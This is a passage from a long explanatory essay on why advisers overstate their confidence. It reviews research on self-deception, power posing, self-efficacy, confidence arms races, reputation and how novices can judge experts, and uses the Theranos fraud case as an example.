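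Schwardmann and van der Weele found self-deception when people were rewarded for persuading others, but Van Zant found almost none with a similar reward. Timing may explain the difference. Schwardmann and van der Weele asked people for their private belief just before they tried to persuade someone face to face, when a sincere belief might help them. In Van Zant's second and third experiments, people gave their private answers after they had sent the client a number, when they had nobody left to convince and no need to control their face or voice. The topic may also matter, because people may find it easier to flatter themselves about their intelligence, as in Schwardmann and van der Weele's study, than about a particular share price, as in Van Zant's.

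If that is right, self-deception should be most common among people who must argue one side in person, such as barristers, salespeople and politicians. Deliberate exaggeration should be most common when advisers are competing for work, when the question is about their own competence, or when a client has stopped listening. Solda describes another case, an experiment by Gary Charness and co-authors in which people stated higher confidence when this could deter a competitor from entering a tournament. Ignorance can produce overconfidence without an audience, and it should matter most where advisers know a little and rarely find out how their advice turned out.

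A client who could get an adviser's honest private opinion would avoid deliberate exaggeration but not sincere overconfidence. Van Zant's participants were still overconfident in their predictions when they answered in private and were paid to be honest.

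## Does faking confidence lead to real skill?

Advisers who exaggerate their skill may hope to acquire it later. "Fake it till you make it" is popular career advice, and if it is right, clients who hire someone pretending to be skilled will soon have a skilled adviser.

The idea is older than the slogan. In *The Gospel of Relaxation*, the American psychologist William James advised people who wanted to feel brave to act as if they were. He reasoned that people control their actions more directly than their feelings, and that feelings tend to follow actions. He had gone further in an 1882 essay, arguing that believing in a result is one of the conditions for achieving it. In the 1920s, the Austrian therapist Alfred Adler asked clients to act as if they already had the qualities they wanted.

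The slogan "fake it 'til you make it" was in use by 1973, when a US appeals court quoted it in a ruling against Glenn W. Turner Enterprises. The company sold self-improvement courses, paid its customers to recruit more customers, and encouraged them to look richer than they were. In Bloomberg Government's *Why ‘Fake It ‘Til You Make It’ Leaves Many Professionals Stuck* (2026), the lawyer and executive coach Jamie Kohen describes the respectable modern version, which holds that if you speak decisively and hide your doubts, competence will follow.

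The slogan "fake it till you make it" combines three claims. The first is that acting confident makes people feel confident. The second is that it wins them chances to learn, such as a job or a turn at the microphone. The third, and most ambitious, is that confidence makes people perform better. Any of these could be true while the others are false. The first has had the most publicity, but feeling more confident doesn't show that someone has become more skilled.

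### Two one-minute poses

*Power Posing* (Carney, Cuddy and Yap, 2010) is the best-known test of the claim about feelings. The psychologists told 42 people that the study was about where to place heart-monitoring electrodes, then arranged each person into two poses for a minute each. Some sprawled, for example with their feet up on a desk, while others folded their limbs in.

Participants then rated how powerful and in charge they felt, from 1 to 4. They could also keep $2 or roll a die for an even chance of $4 or nothing. The sprawling group felt more powerful (2.57 against 1.83), and more of them gambled (86% against 60%). Saliva samples taken before and after the poses showed that their testosterone, a hormone associated with dominance, rose and their cortisol, a stress hormone, fell. Both hormones moved the opposite way in the other group. Carney and colleagues concluded that in some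 situations people can "fake it 'til they make it".

The percentages in the gambling result amount to only 19 of 22 people against 12 of 20. The paper reported a test statistic of 3.86, just above the 3.84 needed for statistical significance, but the most common version of the same test gives 3.77, just below that threshold.

In 2015 Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the study with 200 people. The participants also said they felt more powerful, as The Psychologist reports, but the researchers found no significant effect on hormones or risk-taking. The next year, Carney posted a statement saying she no longer believed the effects were real and advising others to stop studying them.

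Cuddy, whose 2012 talk made the poses famous, disagrees. In *The State of the Science*, she points out that Carney's statement contained no new data, and that Carney co-wrote a 2017 paper acknowledging that six preregistered studies, taken together, showed a reliable effect on how powerful people felt. This is a fair point, though the 2017 paper also said the studies could not rule out that the effect was an artefact of the experiments.

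The largest meta-analysis, which Robert Körner and colleagues published in 2022, covers 88 studies and 9,779 people. It found that people in expansive positions reported feeling better about themselves. Members of the team write in The Conversation's *If you stand like Wonder Woman or Superman, will you feel stronger?* that the effects on behaviour were less reliable and more subject to publication bias, and that those on hormones and heart rate were not significant. Cuddy no longer makes claims about hormones. She argues that the commercial laboratories that analysed the saliva gave unreliable readings, which would undermine both the original result and the failures to repeat it.

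The size of the poses' effect on feelings is also uncertain. *Evaluating Dr. Cuddy's Claim* (Lakens, 2026) gives the effect on felt power as 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a typical person in an expansive pose reports feeling more powerful than about 64% of people in a contracted one. But participants may be reporting what they think researchers want to hear, and the effect is larger in studies that don't disguise their purpose.

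Lakens's best example is a study of 108 German fourth graders. Children who had held an expansive pose for a minute were more likely to report a good relationship with their teacher, although they had not met the teacher since posing. Lakens concludes that they must have been responding to what the experimenters seemed to expect. That is probably too strong, because a child in a good mood might sincerely think more warmly of a teacher.

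Körner points out in a press release on idw, a German science news service, that few studies included people in an ordinary posture, so the difference between expansive and contracted poses could come from either one. Cuddy accepts that in another meta-analysis, of 73 studies, contracted poses seemed to account for more of the difference. If so, someone waiting for a job interview has more to gain by not slouching than by standing in an expansive pose.

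Cuddy also argues that gambling was too narrow a test of behaviour, and cites studies of creativity and pain tolerance. Lakens checked the studies she cites and found that most of their significant results came from small samples and exploratory analyses. One of the studies, on risk-taking, found no effect of posing, and one article she cites does not seem to exist.

The most relevant evidence on skill is a study of 570 undergraduates described by PsyPost. Students who held power poses said they felt more powerful, but they were no better at negotiating or abstract thinking.

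### Confidence and performance

Perhaps two minutes of posing is too weak a treatment, and deeper confidence would do more. The main theory behind this idea comes from Bandura's *Self-efficacy* (1977). Self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry out the actions needed for a result. A student who is certain that revising every evening leads to good marks, but doubts she can keep it up, has low self-efficacy for revising. Bandura argued that people with stronger self-efficacy take on more, put in more effort and persist longer when things go badly.

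Bandura argued that people come to believe they can do something through their own successes, which influence them most, and also through watching others succeed, persuasion, and bodily signs such as a racing heart. He cited evidence that people with phobias improved more when they faced the thing they feared than when they imagined facing it. Therapists demonstrated the task, broke it into steps and did it alongside the client, rather than asking the client to act fearless. The client then succeeded and had a reason to feel capable. Someone who repeats "I can do this" before a meeting is relying on persuasion alone. Bandura also warned that expecting to do well does not help people who lack the necessary abilities.

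In *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism* (2015), Tenney, Logg and Moore tested whether raising people's expectations improves their results. In one experiment, 102 people practiced guessing the ages of strangers in photographs. The researchers then told a randomly chosen half that they would probably get 70% right on the real test, and the other half 30%. After this feedback, the first group expected to score 66% and the second 44%. Other participants, who knew that the groups had been formed at random, predicted how each group would do and could win money for being accurate.

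The researchers did the same with maths problems and with *Where's Waldo?* puzzles, in which people search a crowded picture for one small figure:

| Test | Score after encouraging feedback | Score after discouraging feedback | Observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages | 43% | 39% | 61% and 47% |
| Maths, online | 45% | 44% | 67% and 55% |
| Maths, in person | 54% | 54% | 76% and 47% |
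| Maths, online again | 38% | 45% | 65% and 50% |
| Finding Waldo | 46% | 44% | 68% and 51% |

Scores differed significantly only in the fourth row, where the discouraged group did better. That difference disappeared after the researchers allowed for practice scores, so the group was probably slightly better at maths to begin with. The first online maths test had 203 test-takers, enough to rule out the 12-point gain that observers expected but not a gain of a few points.

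The researchers had talked these people into sincere confidence. People who only act confident, and privately expect to fail, would presumably gain even less.

Experiments have had mixed results on whether raising people's confidence improves their performance. Zacharopoulos, Binetti and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Self-Efficacy on Visual Discrimination Sensitivity*, used fake feedback to raise people's confidence in their eyesight, and those people then improved more than a control group at telling similar images apart. In another false-feedback experiment, *Success and Failure Effect on Self-Efficacy and Performance*, people with higher self-efficacy performed better, but those who got positive feedback did no better than those who got negative feedback, which suggests that confidence did not cause the better performance.

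### Persistence and practice

Defenders of the maxim can reply that these tests lasted minutes, while skill takes months to develop. On this view, confidence helps by keeping people at a task until they learn it.

The Waldo experiment gives this reply some support. People who got encouraging feedback searched for an average of 15.0 minutes, significantly longer than the 12.4 minutes for the others. They found only 0.28 more Waldos, which could be chance. Taking the figures at face value, each additional Waldo took about nine more minutes of searching, compared with little more than two minutes for each one the discouraged group found. The encouraged group seem to have spent most of their extra time on pictures they could not solve. But nobody was teaching them to search better, and persistence might help more in a task where each attempt improves the next.

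Research on learning physical movements comes closer to testing that. In these studies, researchers raise some learners' expectations, for example by telling them they are doing better than others, and later test how well they learned the movement. The published studies show an average benefit of 0.54 standard deviations. McKay, Bacelar and colleagues (2023), in *The combination of reporting bias and underpowered study designs*, corrected for researchers' tendency to publish successes and leave failures unpublished. The estimate fell to 0.26, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.63. When they put two extreme results back in, the estimate fell to zero.

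McKay and colleagues also estimated that the studies had, on average, an 8% chance of finding a significant effect. Yet 44% of the results were significant, which is hard to explain unless many nonsignificant ones went unpublished. A small benefit may still exist, but the published studies are poor evidence for it.

### Success raises confidence

Many people believe the maxim because they have seen confident people succeed. But success also makes people confident, and a bystander can't easily tell which came first.

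*A Meta‐Analytic Investigation of the Within‐Person Self‐Efficacy Domain* (Sitzmann and Yeo, 2013) pooled studies that followed the same people over time. When people's self-efficacy was higher than usual, they tended to do better afterwards, with a correlation of 0.23. But practice alone could explain this. A learner driver gets both better and more confident over 20 lessons, so her confidence at lesson 10 will predict her driving at lesson 11 even if confidence has no effect on driving.

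After removing this steady upward trend, Sitzmann and Yeo found a nonsignificant correlation of only 0.06 between self-efficacy and later performance. The correlation between past performance and later self-efficacy fell only from 0.40 to 0.30. *Revisiting the Within-Person Self-Efficacy and Performance Relation* (2006) found the same pattern in students' exam results and in a laboratory computer task. Students became more confident after doing well, but their added confidence was not followed by better performance.

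Confidence can help in some circumstances even when the average is near zero. In Sitzmann and Yeo's analysis, the correlation between self-efficacy and later performance reached 0.33 under the most favourable conditions. Even then, past performance affected confidence more than confidence affected later performance.

### When the maxim works

The best argument for the maxim applies to people who can do more than they think. Bandura noted that people who avoid or quickly abandon something they fear never find out that they could have coped, so they stay afraid. If such a person acts confident long enough to try, the attempt gives them the evidence they lacked. They can then stop pretending, because their confidence had been too low for their ability.

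Acting confident also wins opportunities. Groups tend to give status to confident members, and overconfident people are more eager to apply for leadership roles, so a capable person who waits to feel ready may lose out to a less capable one who doesn't wait. Kohen accepts that projecting confidence can help young lawyers through their first years, because they learn to practise law mostly on the job.

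An invented example shows how much this could matter. Two people learning Spanish each make 50 mistakes in their first conversation, and each conversation cuts the number by 2%. One pretends to be at ease and has 100 conversations in a year, while the other waits to feel ready and has 20. By the end of the year, the first makes about 7 mistakes per conversation and the second about 33. Pretending helped only because it led to more conversations.

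This example is a favorable case for the maxim. The learner finds out about mistakes at once, because the other person looks puzzled or corrects them, and the only harm is the learner's own brief embarrassment. An amateur who fakes confidence when investing his own savings also bears the risk himself, but he may need years to find out whether he was skilled or lucky, and he can lose a lot in the meantime. A locksmith who bluffs her way into a job will know within minutes whether she can open the door, but if she breaks the lock, the customer pays for it.

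### When other people rely on the claim

Suppose a new financial adviser passes herself off as experienced. She gives good advice to half her clients at first, and improves steadily until she gives it to 80% of them by her hundredth client. By then, pretending has worked for her. But about 35 of those 100 clients got bad advice, compared with 20 if they had gone to an adviser who was already skilled. The other 15 got bad advice because she was still learning, which they didn't know.

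Clients usually come to an adviser with a decision to make, so they need accuracy more than encouragement. Most people seem to recognise that these needs differ. Tenney, Logg and Moore told 80 people someone's true chance of success, such as 65%, and asked what she should believe it was. Participants recommended more optimism if she needed motivation to work hard than if she had to base important decisions on the estimate. A runner loses little by overrating her chances before a race, but clients who remortgage on an inflated forecast could lose their home.

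Pretending can also slow an adviser's learning, because someone who claims to know the answer cannot easily ask a colleague for help. Kohen observes that professionals who focus on sounding certain have less energy left for judgment, and that colleagues hesitate to challenge senior people, who may take the silence for agreement. She suggests that professionals give a first view and say what they still need to confirm. This gives beginners practice without misleading clients. Hospitals do something similar when they let trainee doctors treat patients under supervision.

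Entrepreneurs face particular pressure to appear confident. Tenney told the David Eccles School of Business, where she teaches, that people expect and value optimism in a founder pitching to investors, whether or not it helps the founder succeed. Observers in her studies consistently overestimated how much optimism would help, and investors who make the same mistake will put too much money into confident founders.

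Elizabeth Holmes is a famous recent example of a founder who claimed more than her product could do. She ran Theranos, a blood-testing company once valued at $9 billion. According to Fortune (2025), she claimed to have a device that could detect many diseases from a few drops of blood, but the technology never worked. Prosecutors said she lied to investors about this from 2010 to 2015. The Standard's *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump to commute her prison sentence* reports that a jury convicted her in 2022 on four counts of fraud and conspiracy, and that she was sentenced to more than 11 years in prison and ordered to pay $452 million in restitution.

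In February 2025, the federal appeals court that had ruled against Turner's company in 1973 upheld Holmes's conviction and sentence. Holmes had argued that the trial judge made legal errors, including by allowing certain testimony, not that founders should be free to exaggerate. Baron reports in *Theranos felon Elizabeth Holmes loses again in court* that the court later rejected a further attempt, leaving her with the Supreme Court or a presidential pardon. In January 2026, her request for President Trump to shorten the sentence was still pending.

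Holmes's crime was deceiving investors, not being optimistic. Founders are often wrong about what they will build, and an honest forecast that fails is not fraud. Fraud requires an intent to deceive, which is much easier to prove when the false statement is about the present. Investors can discount a forecast such as "We expect this device to run hundreds of tests one day," but they usually can't verify "This device runs them now," a claim the founder can check. Holmes could have told investors that the device did not work yet and still sounded sure that it would.

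## What happens to trust in advice when confidence is cheap?

The investors in Theranos trusted one founder, but most people who want advice can choose among several advisers. Clients may leave an adviser who admits doubt, in which case competition rewards exaggeration, even though it ought to protect clients by letting them leave an adviser they feel has misled them.

Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, tested this in three experiments in which people sold advice. Ariely (2009), in *We're Swayed by Confidence More than Expertise*, describes what appears to be the first. Volunteers guessed the weights of people in photographs and earned money for correct answers. Before each guess, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers, who had each divided 100% among weight ranges. A cautious adviser might put 70% on 170 to 179 pounds and 15% on the range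 either side, while a bold one might put all 100% on 170 to 179. Buyers saw the percentages but not the weights, so they knew how sure each adviser was but not what the adviser had guessed.

Buyers preferred confident advisers. As the rounds went on, advisers made their advice more and more precise, but no more accurate. According to a New Scientist article that Elfenbein (2009) reposted as *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

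In the second experiment, each buyer had only one adviser and decided whether to buy. Advisers were still overconfident, and this still helped them sell, but their overconfidence no longer escalated. In the third, competition increased overconfidence even though the advisers differed in quality and the better ones could have competed on that instead.

Confidence had a large influence in the experiments because buyers had nothing else to go on at the start. Choosing the most confident adviser is sensible when confident advisers are more often skilled. Real clients also see prices, hear recommendations and meet the adviser. The experiments therefore show that competition can inflate confidence, but not how much it does so among lawyers or fund managers. Van Zant points out that researchers can rarely measure advisers' overconfidence outside the laboratory, but he cites evidence that overconfident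 financial advisers encourage excessive trading and that over-optimistic lawyers lead clients into costly litigation.

Radzevick and Moore put much of the blame on customers, who reward confidence, penalise errors too little and so end up "getting what they paid for". This is a little unfair to individual customers. Someone who checks an adviser's record does all the work, while most of the benefit goes to the adviser's other clients, who get more careful forecasts. Customers as a group would gain from checking more, but each has a reason to leave it to the others.

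### The arms race

Suppose two equally good advisers split 100 clients evenly. In Price and Stone's experiments, two thirds of students preferred to hire the overconfident adviser. If these clients choose the same way, an adviser who starts to exaggerate their confidence will have 67 clients and the honest rival 33. Once the rival exaggerates too, each has 50 again, but the clients now hear inflated figures from both. The first adviser to stop exaggerating will lose 17 clients.

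Moore and Bazerman (2022), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, describe the same process among politicians as a confidence "arms race", in which each candidate tries to look surer than the others. If they all show as much confidence as possible, voters can no longer use it to tell them apart.

Candidates have some reason to think that confidence wins votes. Moore and Bazerman cite a study of US presidential campaigns by Harold Zullow and Martin Seligman, in which the more optimistic candidate won nine elections out of ten. But they explain that this is weak evidence that optimism causes victory, because an incumbent running in a strong economy has good reason to be optimistic and would probably win anyway.

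Politicians, like the candidates in Tenney and colleagues' videos, can seem sure without committing to a result. Moore and Bazerman give the example of Joe Biden, who took less risk by promising to "build back better" than he would have by promising a specific rate of economic growth. Some leaders make definite claims they privately doubt. In January 2020, Donald Trump said that the United States had the coronavirus "totally under control", and in March he told the journalist Bob Woodward that he liked to play the virus down to avoid a panic. A leader may sincerely think such reassurance does good, but it still makes the confidence of leaders in general less informative.

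People can also pick up confidence from others without deciding to exaggerate. Cheng, Anderson and Tenney (2021), in *The social transmission of overconfidence*, propose that people adjust their opinion of themselves to the confidence that others in their group display. A trainee in an office full of bold forecasters might then become bolder too.

The reflective people Palmeira and Heath studied saw moderately confident advisers as more expert, so advisers have less reason to claim near-certainty to clients like them.

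### When inflated confidence still ranks advisers

Inflation does not necessarily make confidence useless. If every shop in a town doubled its prices, shoppers could still find the cheapest one. Suppose three advisers are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time. The table shows what they might tell clients:

| Adviser's real accuracy | Everyone adds 15 points | Everyone adds 40 points | Weaker advisers add more |
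|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 100% | 95% |
| 70% | 85% | 100% | 92% |
| 80% | 95% | 100% | 90% |

When every adviser adds 15 points, their order stays the same, and a client who knows about the inflation can subtract 15 to recover the true figures. If each adds 40, all three reach the ceiling and the client can't tell them apart. In the last column, a client who picks the most confident adviser gets the worst one.

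Even the harmless-looking case puts honest advisers at a disadvantage. If clients have learned to subtract 15 points from an adviser's stated confidence, they will assume that an adviser who is right 75% of the time, and says so, is right only 60% of the time. To convince them of the true figure, the adviser has to say "90%". Suspicious clients can therefore keep the exaggeration going, just as trusting clients do.

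In August 2026, Dawson and de Meza argued in *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life* that an arms race of this kind has inflated people's beliefs about themselves, but that these beliefs still contain information. They compare self-belief to a peacock's tail, which peahens can rely on as a sign of health because it is so heavy that only a healthy bird can carry it and survive. Similarly, a novice driver who feels like an expert will probably crash, while a nearly expert driver with the same belief probably won't. Able people also gain more from self-belief, because it brings opportunities but ability determines how far people go afterwards. They can therefore sustain more self-belief than less able people can.

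To test this, Dawson and de Meza reanalyzed data from a large replication of Kruger and Dunning's work, with several thousand participants. They grouped people by how well they expected to do, whereas Kruger and Dunning had grouped them by how well they did. People with high expectations performed better and were also more overconfident. Grouping by expectation can produce the link with overconfidence by itself, since people who overestimate by chance are more likely to land in the top group. Dawson and de Meza say that their method treats chance in the scores and chance in the predictions equally, which should solve this problem.

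If advisers are like these test-takers, the most confident will still tend to be the best. But the comparison is doubtful, because the argument depends on who bears the consequences of a mistake. Overconfident drivers crash their own cars, but when an overconfident adviser is wrong, the client usually bears the loss. Advisers who only pretend to be confident also avoid the losses that come from acting on a false belief. For example, an estate agent who promises a quick sale without believing in it will not stake their own savings on it. Dawson and de Meza's case is therefore strongest for sincere confidence among people who bear the results, such as drivers and founders who put their own money into small firms.

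### Is advice a market for lemons?

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Suppose half the used cars for sale are good, worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to the owner, and half are bad ("lemons"), worth $4,000 to a buyer and $3,000 to the owner. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $7,000. Owners of good cars won't sell for that, so only lemons are left, and once buyers realise this they offer no more than $4,000. No good cars are sold, although each is worth $2,000 more to a buyer than to its owner.

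Honest advisers may withdraw for similar reasons. Someone who keeps losing clients by saying "60%" may leave the business to people who say "90%". The article that Elfenbein reposted describes something like this on politicised subjects such as global warming, where scientists who stress uncertainty lose out to more emphatic lobbyists and activists. It quotes Moore on what a responsible scientific adviser should do: "I'm not sure that I have a great answer."

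But the owner of a good car in Akerlof's market can only accept a low price or keep the car. A skilled adviser can also stay in business by exaggerating. Clients then keep the skilled adviser and lose only the honest forecast, a smaller loss than the car buyers suffer.

Clients also differ from Akerlof's buyers, who know they may be getting a lemon and offer less. Many clients take a confident adviser at face value, so they keep paying high fees and the market does not shrink. Since many never learn that the advice was poor, it can sell for a long time at the price of good advice.

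Akerlof noted that sellers can restore trust with guarantees and brand names, and that licences serve a similar purpose for doctors and barbers. Most advisers can't guarantee a forecast, but they can build a reputation.

### Credibility through restraint

An adviser who will face the same people again has a reason not to exaggerate. Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), in *Fool Me Once*, studied this in a laboratory game with 690 participants, in groups of five investors and one adviser. In each round, an investor could keep 7 units of money or put them into a project. Each person who invested received the number of people investing plus the project's quality score, which ranged from 0 to 5. Anyone who invested alone lost money. If all five invested, they lost money at quality 0 or 1, broke even at 2 and made a profit at 3 or more. To expect a profit, an investor therefore had to believe both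 that the project was good and that others would join in.

Only the adviser received a tip about the quality, and the tip was right 80% of the time. The adviser then recommended investing or not investing. The adviser earned 10 units if all five invested at any quality above 0, and otherwise usually earned 2. At quality 1, the adviser therefore profited from advice that cost the investors money.

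Groups first played ten rounds without advice, and by the tenth only 25% of investors were still investing. Earnings rose for both investors and advisers once advisers could give advice. In the four main versions of the game, only 12 of the 84 advisers consistently recommended investing whenever it suited them. Another 24 did so only when the tip was 2 or higher, and 20 only when it was higher still. The remaining 28 followed no consistent rule.

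Advisers who showed moderate restraint earned the most. In groups that had been investing little, advisers who waited for a tip of 2 or higher were more than twice as likely as other advisers to earn above the median. Advisers chose their own strategies, so the restrained ones may have been better at the game in other ways. But in another version of the game, a computer always gave the self-serving advice. These automated advisers earned no more than the human ones, and their investors earned less.

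Advisers lost influence after giving bad advice, whether the tip had been wrong or too few people had followed the recommendation. When advisers moved to new groups that could see a summary of their earlier results, those who had given more bad advice attracted fewer followers.

Cooper and colleagues also let advisers report the tip itself, such as "4", along with the recommendation, but this had no significant effect on earnings. Making the tips more accurate raised earnings significantly, and by more than the drop in wrong tips alone would explain. Investors seem to have followed advisers more readily when they knew the advisers were well informed.

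All this happened in a setting that favours honest advice. Investors, unlike a couple choosing a divorce lawyer, saw the true quality after every round, played 20 rounds with the same adviser, and received the next adviser's record.

### Trusting people who agree

Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that when people aren't told the right answer, they judge advisers by comparing the advice with their own opinions, giving most weight to the opinions they feel sure of. Someone who is certain that Lisbon is in Portugal doesn't need to check a map to lose trust in an adviser who puts it in Spain.

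This can work surprisingly well. For a question with two possible answers, let a be the chance that the client is right and b the chance that the adviser is. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

chance of agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

The table applies this to an adviser who is right 80% of the time and one who is right 60% of the time:

| Client's chance of being right | Agrees with the 80% adviser | Agrees with the 60% adviser | Difference |
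|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 51% | 2 points |
| 70% | 62% | 54% | 8 points |
| 95% | 77% | 59% | 18 points |

A client who is nearly guessing can hardly tell the two advisers apart by how often they agree with the client, but on questions where the client is 95% likely to be right, the better adviser agrees noticeably more often. So clients who know which of their own opinions are reliable can learn about an adviser's skill without seeing any results.

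To test this, Pescetelli and Yeung had 46 people judge 500 times which of two boxes contained more dots, at a difficulty set so that they were right about 70% of the time. After most judgments, one of four recorded advisers gave an opinion, and the participant could then revise their answer. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. All four said "I'm sure" half the time, but in each pair one adviser was always right when sure, while the other was no more accurate when sure than when unsure. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the rest heard no tone.

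Participants gave higher ratings to accurate advisers and to those whose certainty was a good guide to whether they were right, and moved further towards these advisers' answers. Pescetelli and Yeung found no reliable difference between people who heard the tone and people who did not, but with only 23 people in each group, they could easily have missed a modest one. Among people who did not hear the tone, the effects on how far they moved were significant, but the effects on ratings fell just short of significance.

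This looks more hopeful than Stanciu and Fiser's finding that people did not correct for an adviser whose stated confidence was always 15 points too high. The two studies probably measured different things. Pescetelli and Yeung call their better advisers calibrated, but those advisers stood out for discrimination, meaning that their answers were more accurate when they said they were sure. People may notice that an adviser's sure answers are better than the hesitant ones without noticing that the adviser is overconfident in all of them.

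The agreement test fails when client and adviser make the same mistakes. Pescetelli and Yeung showed this with another 46 people and four new advisers, whose accuracy and agreement they set separately. These are the expected results over ten questions, of which the participant gets seven right and three wrong:

| Adviser | Right answers | Agrees with participant | Agrees when participant is wrong |
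|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, often agrees | 8 | 8 | 1.5 of 3 |
| Accurate, often disagrees | 8 | 6 | 0.5 of 3 |
| Inaccurate, often agrees | 6 | 8 | 2.5 of 3 |
| Inaccurate, often disagrees | 6 | 6 | 1.5 of 3 |

The accurate adviser who often disagrees is the most useful of the four, catching on average 2.5 of the participant's three mistakes, while the inaccurate adviser who often agrees catches 0.5. Yet participants who never heard the tone rated the agreeing advisers as more competent, and accuracy made no clear difference to their ratings, though accurate advisers still influenced their answers slightly more. Participants who heard the tone rated advisers mainly by accuracy, but they also rated advisers somewhat higher for agreeing.

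A client and an adviser who read the same newspaper or trained at the same firm will often make the same mistakes. In computer simulations of larger groups, Pescetelli and Yeung found that people who judge one another by agreement can form lasting clusters with similar biases. A dishonest adviser can also exploit this test. In *The Expert and the Charlatan*, Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues study how people choose between expert advice on economic policy and populist advice, which repeats commonly held beliefs even when they are wrong. The populist will seem well informed to anyone who holds those beliefs.

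Agreement also changes how sure the client feels. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* reports experiments on people who received advice close to their own first opinion from a high-quality adviser. Their estimates hardly changed, so their accuracy hardly improved, but their confidence rose significantly. Some increase is often justified. Suppose a client is correctly 70% sure of an answer, and an independent adviser who is right 80% of the time gives the same one. The chance that the answer is right is then about 90%. But if the adviser merely read the same article as the client, the chance is still 70%, and a client who doesn't realise this will be 20 percentage points too sure.

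### How can a novice choose between experts?

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, asked whether a novice can have good reasons for believing one expert over another when the two disagree. The novice lacks the expertise to settle the question directly, so Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice might use instead: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, the opinions of people who assess experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. An adviser who is good at seeming skilled can fake some of these much more easily than others.

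Arguments are the easiest sign of expertise to fake, because a novice often cannot tell whether an expert's premises are true or whether they support the conclusion. Goldman suggested that the novice can still notice which expert does better in debate, for instance by answering objections that the other does not answer. He also considered quick, smooth replies a possible sign of knowledge, but warned that practised debaters and well-coached witnesses can be fluent without knowing more. A novice who relies on fluency is therefore again using the confidence heuristic.

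Goldman argued that agreement among experts adds no evidence if the others merely repeat the first. If a guru has a thousand followers who would believe whatever he said, a novice should give all their opinions together no more weight than the guru's alone. An adviser can therefore fake a consensus by recruiting loyal supporters. Honest experts can also create a false consensus by accident, if each of them defers to the colleague who sounded surest.

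Assessment by others includes degrees, licences and professional awards. An adviser cannot pass a well-supervised examination by sounding confident, so a medical licence is hard to fake without forgery. Assessors who rely on their impressions are less dependable. The human resources consultants in Ronay and colleagues' study judged candidates professionally, yet they still favoured the overconfident ones. A novice would do well to ask how an adviser earned a credential, because some organisations award impressive titles to anyone who pays.

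Novices can often understand an adviser's interests and biases. It takes no medical knowledge to see why a doctor paid by a drug company might recommend its drug. A confident manner cannot remove a published conflict of interest, though an adviser can keep other conflicts secret. But knowing an adviser's interests does not help a novice spot sincere overconfidence, and an adviser who earns a commission may still be right.

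Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. Novices can use them to confirm expertise they don't have themselves. Someone who knows no astronomy cannot check how an astronomer predicts an eclipse, but can see whether it happens on the day. A householder who knows nothing about refrigeration can tell whether the engineer's repair made the air conditioner work again.

A track record is easy to fake unless the claims are specific and someone other than the adviser records the results. A swindler could write to 3,200 people, telling half that a share will rise this week and half that it will fall, and then repeat this each week with only those who got the correct forecast. After five weeks, 100 people will have seen five correct forecasts in a row. Even if they checked every result, they would be deceived, because they cannot see the forecasts sent to the other 3,100.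 Ordinary advisers create a milder version of this effect when they mention only their successes.

David Coady (2006), in *When Experts Disagree*, agreed with Goldman that counting experts is often a bad idea, but denied that opinions which depend on one another never add weight. Whether a follower's opinion counts as evidence depends on how the follower chose whom to follow. Suppose a family doctor knows too little about knee surgery to form her own view, and always backs the surgeon she trusts. If she comes to trust 90% of the good surgeons she deals with but only 50% of the poor ones, her support multiplies the odds that this surgeon is good by 1.8.

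The example depends on the family doctor seeing how the surgeon's patients recover. If she picks surgeons by how sure they sound, she may trust good and poor ones equally often, and then her support is no better evidence for a patient than the support of the guru's followers. Coady qualified his defence of counting experts, and drew on economists' work on information cascades, in which people copy those who chose before them and set aside what they know themselves. The first few choices can then determine what everyone appears to believe.

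## Does admitting uncertainty cost an adviser trust?

Experiments suggest that people mind an adviser who seems unsure much more than a self-assured adviser who says that the future is uncertain. An honest adviser who seems self-assured may therefore be able to say "60%" and stay in business. Advisers still compete to sound confident because clients sometimes leave those who admit doubt.

### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

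*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, a 2018 paper by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, tested whether people trust advisers less for admitting uncertainty. In 11 studies, 4,806 people received advice about an uncertain event and then forecast it. Many of them predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more for correct predictions. The advice was always good because it came from well-calibrated betting markets.

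Gaertig and Simmons varied the adviser's confidence and the certainty of the advice separately. Some advisers began with "I am not sure", and others did not. Some said which team would win, and others gave a probability or a range of scores. The table compares ratings of several wordings with ratings of the flat prediction "The Chicago Cubs will win". It draws on Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) and on *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post by an academic who makes population projections for local councils:

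| Wording | Rating compared with the flat prediction |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but I think the Cubs will win" | Lower |
| "The Cubs will probably win" | Lower |
| "I am 57% confident that the Cubs will win" | About the same |
| "The Cubs are more likely to win" | No lower |
| "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" | Higher |

People were also no less likely to follow the uncertain advice than the certain advice. In the last two studies, given two advisers, about five in six people chose the one who said "about a 57% chance" or similar over the one who made a flat prediction. They had good reason to, because someone who flatly predicts a win for every 57% favourite will be wrong about 43 times in 100.

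Gaertig and Simmons concluded that advisers have no realistic incentive to be overconfident. This goes too far, because they compared honest probabilities with predictions stated as certain, not with inflated probabilities. An adviser who says an event has a 57% chance may do well against a rival who says it "will" happen but lose to one who says 75%. Students in Price and Stone's study preferred an adviser who said 80% to one who said 65%, and Gaertig and Simmons found that uncertain advice was more popular when the stated probability was larger.

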